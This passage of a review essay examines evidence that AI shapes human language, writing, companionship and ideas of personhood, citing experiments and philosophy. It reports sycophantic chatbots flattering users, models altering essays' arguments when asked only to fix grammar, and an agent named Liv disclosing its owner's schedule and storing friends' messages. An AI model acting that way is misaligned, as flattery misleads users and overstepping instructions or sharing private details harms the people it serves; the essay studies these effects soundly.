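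Yakura and colleagues note that people copy human conversation partners about as much as they copy the chatbot. The chatbot seems to have had no more influence on its listeners than a person would, so its wider influence must come mainly from how many people talk to the same few models. The researchers ask whether associations and ways of thinking might spread in the same way. We can't tell from their results, since swapping "cup" for "mug" takes no effort and three minutes is a short time.

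### Help with writing

AI can influence what people write as well as how they word it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which Padmakumar and He found that essays became less diverse when people wrote them with a model, while Doshi and Hauser found that AI-generated ideas made individual stories better but more alike. It is therefore sensible for a writer to accept such help, even though readers end up with less variety. More inventive prompts may not solve the problem. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) reports that collections of AI-written texts introduce new content more slowly than human collections, even when researchers vary the prompts.

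Many studies compare purely human text with purely AI text, as *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out, but most people presumably write something in between. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 55 who could use a chatbot however they liked. Of these, 28 wrote most of the text themselves, including 12 who refused to let the chatbot write anything, and the other 27 relied on it heavily. Heavy use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. Heavy users also more often found their essays uncreative and not in their own voice.

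Participants were randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but they chose how much to use it. People without a strong opinion about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write their essay, and would have written a more neutral one anyway. The 70% therefore can't be taken as the effect of heavy use. Comparing all 55 participants who had the chatbot with the 45 who didn't would be a fairer test.

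A second part of the study avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared the revisions. The students had made fairly small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes in a common direction and produced essays that differed in content from anything the students had written.

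This happened even when the researchers asked the models only to correct grammar. One student had argued that America was not ready for the cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. The "corrected" version reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. These were small, cheap models, and better ones may follow that instruction more faithfully. The experiment also measured only what the models proposed. The students had no chance to reject the changes, and people might have kept only some of them.

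When AI makes writing more uniform, the shared style may suit some writers better than others. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), an experiment with Indian and American participants, found that an AI assistant moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

AI help can also change what people think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant set to argue for one side. It shifted the opinions in their posts and in a survey taken straight afterwards, though the survey's timing means the shift may not have lasted. Commercial assistants don't usually favour one side so openly, but a slight bias in a popular model would shift all its users' views in the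 same direction.

Abdulhai and colleagues also looked for such effects in peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Another analysis had classed 21% of these reviews as AI-generated or heavily AI-edited. Those reviews gave scores about a point higher on average than human ones and put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance. Reviewers who delegate their work may be more lenient or less expert to begin with, so AI may not account for the whole difference. If it accounts for even part of the difference, AI is already influencing which research gets published.

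### The tone of new websites

The broadest evidence on whether AI makes public writing more uniform comes from *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026). They drew 33 monthly samples of websites from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025, and corrected for the archive's growth and its many copies of popular sites. They took the longest paragraph from the oldest saved copy of each page and kept it if it was in English and had at least 100 words. Pangram's commercial detector classed each paragraph as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. By mid-2025, about 35% of new websites were classed as AI-assisted or AI-generated, up from practically none before ChatGPT.

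The team also asked 853 US adults about six supposed effects of AI text and tested each by checking whether a related measure rose or fell with the monthly share of AI text.

| Supposed effect | Adults who agreed | Measure | Correlation with AI share | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer unique ideas and viewpoints | 60.9% | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Artificially cheerful writing | 72.0% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
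| More false information | 75.1% | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| A uniform style | 83.0% | Similarity of style between pages | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Fewer links to sources | 69.9% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Longer texts with less content | 60.7% | How far the text can be compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 |

Most people believed in all six effects, but only the first two found statistical support. (The published answers on false information add up to 110%. If one of them is a misprint, a majority still agreed, whichever it is.)

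The failure to find the other effects is weak evidence that they don't exist. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be significant. The true correlation for style could plausibly be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.54, a range that includes the 0.47 found for meaning. The paper also describes its measure of style in two different ways. In one description, it counts shared sequences of three characters, which depend on a page's subject as well as its style. For accuracy, 50 fact-checkers each examined claims from five articles. That is at most 250 articles, or seven or eight a month, too few to detect anything but a large decline.

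The two positive results have the opposite weakness. The share of AI text rose almost throughout the period, so it would correlate with anything else that rose steadily between 2022 and 2025. If shops and marketing firms launched a growing share of new sites, for example, the web would have become more cheerful and repetitive even without AI. Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, so 33 of them contain less information than 33 independent observations, and the *p*-values are smaller than they should be. The evidence would be more convincing if the tone changed most in the months when AI use jumped, or first on the kinds of site that adopted AI first.

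Dolezal and colleagues also compared AI and human pages directly, which doesn't depend on the trend. They found that AI pages were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than human pages were, and scored about twice as high for positive tone. More of the AI pages may be advertising, which is cheerful whoever writes it, and this could explain the difference in tone. The difference in similarity is small, at 0.070 against 0.053 on a scale where 1 means the same content. If AI pages make up 35% of all pages, and their similarity to human pages lies halfway between those two figures, the average similarity across all pages is only 12% higher than among human pages alone.

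All these figures describe web pages. If AI writes a third of new sites in a cheerful tone, the web becomes more cheerful even if no one has changed how they write. To test step 4 of the loop, researchers would have to check whether the pages people still write without AI have also become more alike.

### Learning to act like a machine

The board game Go provides good evidence that AI can change what people do. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and one of its moves was one it estimated a human would play once in 10,000 times. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the quality of professional players' decisions had hardly improved since 1950, then rose suddenly after that match. As well as copying the program, players began to find moves unlike both AlphaGo's and those of earlier players, so in this case a machine made human behaviour more varied.

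Go players had an unusually strong reason to learn from a machine that could beat them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which people imitated an AI's better but unintuitive solution, but the people who learned from them did not keep it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports a more lasting effect. The experiment followed 30 small populations through five generations of eight players, with three machines in the first generation of half the populations. The machines permanently changed how people played when they found strategies that people rarely discover but can easily learn and pass on.

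In August 2026 several outlets covered a paper in *AI & Society* under headlines such as *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic* (Tangermann, 2026). Inci Toral-Manson, a marketing researcher at the University of Birmingham, wrote the paper with colleagues in Denmark and Sweden. They propose that customers who deal repeatedly with humanlike service robots and chatbots may come to feel most competent when they behave in ways a machine can easily process. They call this "robotoid humanness".

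A theoretical paper proposes that interacting with customer service AI can reshape how people see themselves. Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026) explains that the paper is theoretical, and Tangermann also notes that nobody has tested its framework in the real world. There was no experiment and so there are no effect sizes, although the University of Birmingham's press release, *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, says the research "has found" this effect.

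The proposed mechanism relies on people's tendency to unconsciously mirror those they talk to. A service robot adapts to the customer, the customer mirrors the robot, and each round reinforces the next. People also correct one another by disagreeing, whereas companies design bots to be agreeable and predictable. Toral-Manson told Nautilus that she sees early signs of the change: people speak differently to voice assistants, write job applications for the software that screens them, and avoid words that might make them sound like a chatbot.

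These adjustments are real, but they look more like tactics than changes of character. Someone who gives a voice assistant short, clear commands may still ramble to her sister. The theory holds only if the habit carries over into conversations with people, as the word "mug" did in the podcast researchers' experiment. The headlines describe a hypothesis that has not yet been tested. Toral-Manson and her colleagues suggest measuring whether people become clearer, more consistent and more predictable over many conversations with AI, and whether the most humanlike systems have the strongest effect.

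### The precedent of print, broadcasting and search

Printers, schools, dictionaries and broadcasters made language more uniform long before AI, and search engines influenced which texts people found. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes the view of Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues that large AI models are more like markets, bureaucracies and the printing press than like humanlike minds. If that is right, AI may be the latest in a series of technologies that changed culture a great deal without changing who counts as human.

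Liapis and Panagopoulos accept the precedent but think that AI combines five features for the first time. It composes new wording instead of retrieving old texts, and offers it as a person is trying to express something. It works fast and in many fields at once. A few companies supply it to very large populations, and users can't see how those companies shaped its preferences. AI can have a standardising effect like a dictionary's, but without a written standard or editors with whom a reader can disagree.

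Most of these features have some precedent. A few broadcasters reached whole nations, and search companies have never fully explained their rankings. A new combination of them might also have familiar effects. Yakura and colleagues compare chatbots to early broadcasting, in which a few sources reached a mass audience. They measured a shift in vocabulary that partly reversed within about two years, and a popular television programme might have roughly the same effect.

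An experiment could test whether conversation with AI has its own effect. Some participants would discuss a subject with a chatbot, while others read the same arguments in an article or heard them from a person. If the first group kept the wording and opinions much longer, AI would have an influence beyond that of a broadcaster. The depth of the change also matters. Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish changes in words, in phrases and genres, in ways of framing an argument, and in concepts. They find substantial evidence of changes in words, mostly short experiments on framing, and no evidence yet of changes in concepts. Even a change in concepts would not show that AI differs from earlier media, since print also changed concepts.

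The clearest difference would be the feedback loop. To show it, researchers would have to follow an expression or a distinction from a model into people's unaided speech, then into a later model that used it even more, and back to people. Nobody appears to have traced the whole loop. The change should also be larger in professions or countries that use AI heavily than in those that hardly use it, and it should begin after they adopt AI. If it appeared equally everywhere, something else would probably be responsible.

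One kind of dependence would not show up in any of these tests. When a model suggests what people would have written anyway, their language doesn't change, so a comparison with the period before AI shows no effect. But if more and more of their writing passes through the model, its maker gains the ability to change common usage later with a single update.

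## AI as friend, partner and family helper

People can also come to depend on AI for company, comfort and the kind of advice they used to get from one another, which is a third way premise 3 could come true. This doesn't require deception, since people who confide in ChatGPT generally know it is a program.

The change would come in stages. Someone starts using a chatbot for homework or recipes, enjoys talking to it and begins to tell it personal things. She misses it when it is unavailable, and in time she takes her problems to it first. So far only her own habits have changed. Her friends and family notice a difference once she finds them slow or critical by comparison, or stops asking them for help. The process may stop at any of these steps.

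### How many people use AI for company

Surveys of companion use give very different figures because they ask different questions. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) cites a nationally representative survey from 2025 in which roughly three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) cites figures showing that 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. A teenager who acts out a detective story with a chatbot character might well count in the first survey but not in the second.

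Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults, a sample matched to the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used a product designed for companionship, so download figures for companion apps miss most of this use.

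Personal conversations are a small part of what people do with AI assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, which found that 1.9% of messages dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Romance is rare even on Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Zhang and colleagues asked 331 continuing users to describe their relationship with chatbots, and 42.3% described a supportive companion, 40.5% a tool or assistant, and 3.6% a romantic or intimate partner.

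### Fast friends

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied the first 15 minutes of getting to know someone. They had 492 university students in Germany exchange written answers online with a partner of the same gender. The questions came from the Fast Friends Procedure, which psychologists designed to make strangers feel close quickly. Some students got small talk questions, and others got "deep talk" questions about things like their most treasured memory. Afterwards, the students rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each with a different degree of overlap.

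The researchers simulated the partners, using answers they had collected in advance from three men and three women and answers that Google's PaLM 2 model wrote for six students it had invented. Random waiting times made the exchange seem live. In the first experiment, the researchers told every participant that the partner was human. The second experiment used only deep talk and added students who believed their partner was an AI. About half of these added students were really reading human answers.

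| Who wrote the answers | Small talk, presented as human | Deep talk, presented as human | Deep talk, presented as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.82 | 4.48 | about 3.7 |
| Humans | 4.33 | 3.85 | about 3.7 |

(The figures in the last column follow from the averages that Kleinert and colleagues published.)

In deep talk, the AI created more closeness than humans did, by 0.63 points, or about 0.36 standard deviations (*p* = 0.028). The researchers had predicted that humans would create more closeness, especially in deep talk. A randomly chosen student with an AI partner would have felt closer than a randomly chosen student with a human partner roughly 60% of the time. Humans scored higher in small talk, but the difference was not statistically significant.

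The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and students felt closer to partners who wrote that way. The human partners believed they were writing to somebody in the same room, which may have made them more careful than an invented student, who has nothing to lose by confiding. There were also only six human partners, so one or two unusually reserved people could account for some of the difference.

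Telling students that their partner was an AI lowered the average rating from 4.17 to 3.72 (about 0.24 standard deviations), and the students also wrote shorter answers. The paper's title says that the AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human", and the AI's lead did shrink to almost nothing under the AI label. However, the test of whether the label changed the lead was not significant (*p* = 0.155). The experiment therefore does not show whether the label removes an advantage specific to the AI or makes people less warm towards any partner.

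These results imply that a fraudster who wants a stranger to feel close to an invented person could do at least as well with an undisclosed 2023 language model as with these human writers. Disclosure weakened the effect, but closeness still rose by about one point when people were told their partner was an AI, compared with 1.2 points when they were told it was human.

*10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2026) found no such penalty. In this experiment, 307 people rated answers from a potential partner's dating profile, all written by a language model. Being told that the answers came from a human or an AI made no significant difference to participants' closeness or romantic interest. They responded to how good and how humanlike the answers seemed. They only had to read, whereas Kleinert's students also had to reveal things about themselves, and people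 may care more about who is listening than about who wrote a text.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

Attachment takes longer than 15 minutes to form. Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 participants talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm, by directly altering the internal activity of a single Llama model. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed interest in getting to know the user.

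At the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But sadness when conversations ended, the main measure of attachment, was 6 points higher with the warm versions and grew over the month, even as people felt less understood by the chatbot. Addiction researchers distinguish "liking" an experience from "wanting" more of it, and here the two diverged.

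Excitement fades in human friendships too, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, but there deeper understanding usually replaces it. Their evidence for growing attachment is less alarming than it sounds, because the sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversation, and people feel similar sadness at the end of a holiday. The fading excitement does show that a developer who tests a chatbot's personality in a single session will overestimate how much people will enjoy it a month later.

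On Character.AI, use and attachment seem to reinforce each other. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots most intensively at the start were later more likely to use them for companionship, and they shared more about themselves with the chatbots. Those who first came for companionship later used the chatbots more intensively.

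Some attachments are much stronger. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,482 social media posts from a campaign against OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. Users mourned the old model's personality even though its replacement was more capable. When the developer of the companion app Soulmate shut it down, most users in another study described the shutdown as a death. Researchers found these people because they were upset, so their reactions don't show how common such grief is.

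### Lonely users and heavy use

Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so a survey that finds heavy users lonelier is weak evidence that the chatbot made them lonely. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest early experiment, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

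People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with real people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the trial was not randomised, though news reports often treat it as the main finding. Someone who falls out with a friend in the second week may feel lonelier and also chat more, and adjusting for her starting score does not correct for that. Use was also light, at 5.3 minutes a day on average and under 28 for the heaviest user.

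The randomised comparisons gave smaller and more mixed results. After controlling for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either of its two voices ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than those who could talk about anything. Loneliness and socialising both fell a little across the whole sample, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

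*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The trial found that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, though with about 90 people in each group it could easily have missed a small one. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Kirk's much larger trial found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks.

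Zhang's year-long survey covers people who chose an AI companion for themselves. Those more involved with chatbots at the end of the year spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being, and the difference in time with people statistically explained most of the link between chatbot use and well-being. The links are weak, with an increase of one standard deviation in intensity of use going with a decline of only about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being through reduced time with people. The researchers measured final chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same final survey, so people may instead have turned to a chatbot after losing touch with their friends.

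### Measuring friends against a chatbot

Talking to AI could change what a person expects from her friends even if she sees them as often as before. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with "sycophantic" AI, which they define as AI that actively affirms whatever the user thinks. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then imagined raising it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

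The longer experiment had 1,364 participants and lasted three weeks. By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among people who used the neutral chatbot. They did not spend less time with others.

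This dissatisfaction was linked to how people compared the AI with humans. People with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and those for whom it had narrowed most tended to be less satisfied. In a further study of 1,099 people, the researchers found no increase in blame after a single conversation. They were testing a simpler explanation, that the chatbot had taken users' side in quarrels and turned them against the people in their lives.

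A fifth of a point is a small change, and the comparison is between two kinds of AI, so it is better evidence about flattery than about chatbots in general. Developers can make a model less flattering, but users may like it less. When 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They chose it mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to.

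### Liv in the group chat

All these participants had agreed to use a chatbot, but a friend's AI agent can reach people who never chose to use one. In February 2026 the engineer Leonardo Borges built Liv, an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude and had a name, a portrait, its own phone number and a sense of humour modelled on his. He added it to nine WhatsApp and Signal groups with 15 to 20 of his friends, who all knew it was an AI agent or soon found out.

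In one group of friends that included a bot named Liv, a mother posted a picture of her baby and later asked, "Liv, why didn't you react to the photo of my son?" Although the question could be read as teasing, Borges and Gill describe her as hurt, and she approved that passage before they released the paper. Another friend was annoyed when Liv forgot Borges's birthday. After a technical failure, a third wrote to check that Liv was okay, and later said that she would never do that for an app. They expected of Liv what people expect of a member of the group, even though they knew Liv was software. One friend maintained that Liv was "still a bot" but also agreed that it was "one of us".

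Liv could also store everything the friends posted, including the baby's photograph, in a memory that only Borges controlled. Borges and Gill therefore distinguish consent to an agent's presence from consent to its processing of what people write. In some groups, nobody had even asked the members whether the agent could be present. Borges lost some privacy too, when Liv answered a lunch invitation by revealing how free his Friday was and when he had a family call. His friends also couldn't tell whether a message from Liv was his decision, a standing instruction or the agent's own initiative, so they didn't know whom to hold responsible for it.

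Three of the twelve friends who answered Borges's questions later built their own agents, and one introduced hers to her parents. Such agents might spread through families this way, without a company advertising them. But when someone in the same circle summoned Meta's standard assistant into a group, a member told it to leave, while Liv stayed. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) expects both attachment and reactance (the urge to resist pressure) to influence how AI spreads.

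The study covers one agent in one circle of friends. Borges built Liv, interpreted the messages alone and now sells a product based on Liv, as he and Gill disclose. Friends who disliked Liv enough to leave a group are probably missing from the data. The paper is good evidence that people can hold an agent they know is an AI to human standards, but it doesn't show how often they will.

### Needing one another less

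In *Let Me Google that For You*, Littlejohn describes phoning his father, a financial adviser, with a question about tax. Halfway through, he apologised for calling when he could have asked ChatGPT. His father didn't know the answer and asked ChatGPT himself, and they spent the rest of the call discussing people's need for help from other people.

*Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* applies this worry to society as a whole, predicting that AI's greatest effects will come from "superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well", which will gradually reduce people's dependence on each other. The author thinks it is a mistake to expect AI merely to worsen existing problems, or to imagine it as an alien species that threatens human survival. The essay began as a ten-minute talk, and the author calls it speculative.

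AI could weaken ties between people even if nobody loves or even likes a machine. People keep up many ties partly because they need things from each other, such as advice, a lift to the hospital or someone to mind the children. A favour creates an obligation to return it, and the two people get to know each other along the way. If a tool provides the help instead, neither happens. Each person is better off for having a quick answer, but people who seldom need each other may have less reason to look after each other.

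Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing this. In May and June 2026 they recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84.4% of them mostly for productivity. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group met more people in person and became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations (*p* = 0.028), enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The time people spent working did not change measurably.

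Some participants described what the argument predicts, such as asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. But only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned turning to people for something the writer would otherwise have got from AI. Others mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, and giving up any absorbing app might have the same effect. A comparison group that gave up online video for two weeks would help separate the two explanations. Participants also knew which group they were in, and more of the one-day group dropped out (26% against 14%), although the result was similar when the researchers corrected for this.

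The effect did not depend on how many minutes a day people had used AI, but it was larger for those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. If so, month-long trials that give new users a chatbot could miss most of its eventual effect on their social lives.

Earlier inventions also let people manage without each other's help. Zhao and colleagues accept this but expect AI to replace such help in far more areas of life. Depending on other people is not always good, though. A woman who can get sound advice about money or the law without her husband is freer to leave him if he treats her badly, and a teenager may ask AI questions he would never ask a parent. Littlejohn's call also suggests that people keep in touch partly for reasons other than need, since he and his father could both have asked ChatGPT but talked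 anyway.

The case for AI companions is strongest for people with few others to turn to. De Freitas and colleagues, whose work Borges and Gill summarise, found that AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, mainly because users felt heard. In a statement from the University of Freiburg, Kleinert's team suggests that chatbots could offer relationship-like experiences "especially for people with few social contacts". Their own experiment can't confirm this, because they recruited students and excluded anyone with mental health difficulties. Zhao's participants apparently had relatives and colleagues to turn to when the chatbot was gone, but a housebound widower might have nobody to talk to if he lost his for two weeks.

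The answer could also differ for children. A child who grows up with an AI helper would form her expectations of people and machines together, whereas an adult who finds a chatbot easier than her friends has decades of friendship to compare it with. None of these trials followed a family raising a child with an AI helper.

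## What it would mean to change the definition of humanity

The friend who agreed that the agent Liv was "one of us" had made room for it in a group chat, without necessarily having a new idea of what a human is. Premise 4, that AI will change who or what people count as human or as a person, is hard to test because "humanity" can mean at least four things:

- **Species:** membership of *Homo sapiens*.
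- **Moral status:** the standing of a being whose interests count for their own sake.
- **Legal personhood:** the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name.
- **Self-image:** people's picture of what makes humans special, such as reason, language or love.

Each of these can change while the others stay fixed. Biologists still disagree about whether Neanderthals were a separate species, but the answer won't change any living person's rights. In 2022 Britain extended its animal-sentience law to octopuses, crabs and lobsters, which gave their welfare official weight but did not make them legal persons. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, although nobody thinks they can feel pain. When Jane Goodall found in 1960 that chimpanzees make tools, her mentor Louis Leakey replied that scientists must now redefine tools, redefine man or accept chimpanzees as human. People generally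 stopped citing toolmaking as unique to humans, but chimpanzees' legal status did not change.

### A town with artificial neighbours

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 residents, 100 are AIs, and nobody knows it. Nobody can tell their bodies from human ones, though no such bodies exist in reality. Each AI behaves exactly like a good neighbour. It returns borrowed ladders, notices when the old man opposite hasn't opened his curtains, and sometimes grumbles about parking.

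The residents mistakenly count the AIs as human, but they mean the same thing by "human" as before. The AIs' moral status doesn't depend on what the residents believe. If the AIs have interests, those interests already count, and if they have none, some of the residents' sympathy is misplaced. The law gives the AIs no rights, though officials will issue them passports and ballot papers by mistake. The residents' idea of what humans are like also stays the same, since they admire the AIs for being decent people.

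Suppose AIs make up half the town. They have half the votes, so an undetected mistake about legal status could decide every election. The residents' picture of humanity may also shift with the behaviour they see around them. Say humans help on 70% of the occasions when someone needs it, and AIs on 95%. The average resident then helps 72.5% of the time if AIs are a tenth of the town, and 82.5% if they are half. A woman who helps 70% of the time used to be about average and now looks rather selfish, although she hasn't changed. Children in the town will grow up with an idea of human kindness that they learned partly from machines. This shift requires both a large number of AIs and a consistent difference between their behaviour and people's.

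When everybody then finds out about the AIs, the discovery doesn't make them members of the species or change what interests they have. But it does create a legal problem, because one AI has a mortgage and another is married. If there were 100 AIs, the town could cancel all such arrangements and treat each AI as somebody's property. If there were 500, cancelling them would ruin many of the humans who had made contracts with AIs, so the town would have a practical reason to recognise some of the arrangements, whatever residents thought about the AIs' minds. The residents would also have to decide whether the kindness they had admired was ever a distinctively human trait.

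If the residents had been told about the AIs from the start, they would probably have kept separate expectations for machines and people. Their idea of ordinary kindness would have drifted less, and the pressure on the law would have come sooner.

### Whether a perfect imitation is a counterfeit

Dennett would presumably have called the undisclosed neighbours counterfeit people. Besides the charge of inconsistency over the intentional stance, he faces one about consciousness. *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people*, a blog post partly written by Anthropic's Claude 2 model, bases this objection on his own argument about zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that acts and functions exactly like a conscious person but experiences nothing. Dennett thought the idea incoherent. He argued that anyone who imagines a zombie properly has to include everything that consciousness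 does, such as remembering a pain, having second thoughts and worrying about one's own worries, and that the zombie then lacks nothing a conscious person has. By the same reasoning, an artificial neighbour that matched a human completely would lack nothing, and so could not be a fake.

The argument works only if AI systems match people very closely. Dennett's zombies have the same internal organisation as people, while a chatbot that passes a Turing test has matched only what people type, often for just five minutes. Claude 2's version simply assumes that the match extends to "inner conversations". However, Dennett argued in 1985 that passing a sufficiently searching Turing test would be good evidence of real thought, and years of living next door to people would be a more searching test than any in a laboratory.

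Dennett's better defence was to distinguish having beliefs from being a person, as Danaher also does. The blog post's author corresponded with him and thought he accepted that even a conscious being might not be a person. Dennett held that personhood requires higher-order desires, meaning desires about one's own desires, and that language models lack them. A smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes she didn't has a higher-order desire, and it may lead her to throw the packet away. A chatbot can write that it wishes it were less eager to please without having a wish that ever governs what it does.

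That is a reasonable thing to say about the chatbots of 2023, but it is much less convincing for the town. Suppose an artificial neighbour notices that it gossips, regrets this, resolves to stop, and over the following months mostly succeeds. Dennett couldn't demand some further hidden ingredient without contradicting his own intentional stance. He would have to accept that the neighbour had higher-order desires or rely on another condition.

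In a 2019 essay, Daniel Dennett compared robots to Superman, who is too invulnerable to make a credible promise. A promise is credible partly because the person who breaks it will suffer for it, and prison would be little hardship for a machine with a backup copy. But a machine's invulnerability depends on how engineers build it and what the law can take from it, so this difference from humans may not be permanent. On Dennett's view, then, a machine that was a good enough neighbour could be a real person with a genuine mind and still be a counterfeit human, because it would deceive people about its origin.

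Schliesser supports the same distinction with the opposite case. People ask what a comatose patient would want, even though she does nothing for them to predict. They ask because they already recognise her as a person, which is a moral or legal status. The town's residents have for years successfully predicted what their artificial neighbours will do by treating them as having beliefs and desires, but they can't tell from that alone whether it would be wrong to switch one off.

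### What people believe about AI minds

Many people are already willing to attribute some sort of mind to AI. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two thirds thought there was at least some possibility that it was, and people who used ChatGPT more rated that possibility higher. Far fewer people say yes when asked directly whether any existing AI is sentient. One in five US adults did in 2023, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025). ChatGPT was the only example most people knew at the time, and these figures may have risen since.

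The same survey helps separate moral status from legal personhood. Of those asked, 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, but only 38% supported legal rights for it, and 69% wanted to ban its development. Many respondents therefore probably think that a sentient machine would matter morally, that it should have no legal rights, and that nobody should make one. These views are consistent only because "person" can mean either a being that matters morally or one that has legal rights.

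Specialists are unsure too. In 2025 Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues published a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The median researcher put the chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034 at 25%, and the median member of the public put it at 30%. (The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) attributes the full 25% to 30% range to the researchers.) The researchers build AI, but few of them study consciousness, so their forecasts are better evidence that the question is open than of what the answer is.

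People can also protect a machine without thinking it has a mind. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who gave their bomb-disposal robots names and promotions, mourned their destruction, and sometimes risked their lives to save them. The soldiers knew that the robots couldn't suffer. One explanation is that abandoning a robot that had become the unit's mascot would have reflected badly on them. The residents of the town might defend an artificial neighbour for similar reasons, so their loyalty would be poor evidence that they had granted it moral status.

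### Whether states will recognise AIs as legal persons

At Davos, Harari asked the leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons. Four American states have ruled it out, starting with Idaho in 2022. The text in *Idaho Legislation* denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", but does not affect the companies and towns that the state already recognised as persons. AI was almost an afterthought in the bill, whose sponsor, *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts, warned her colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves, and brothels staffed by robots.

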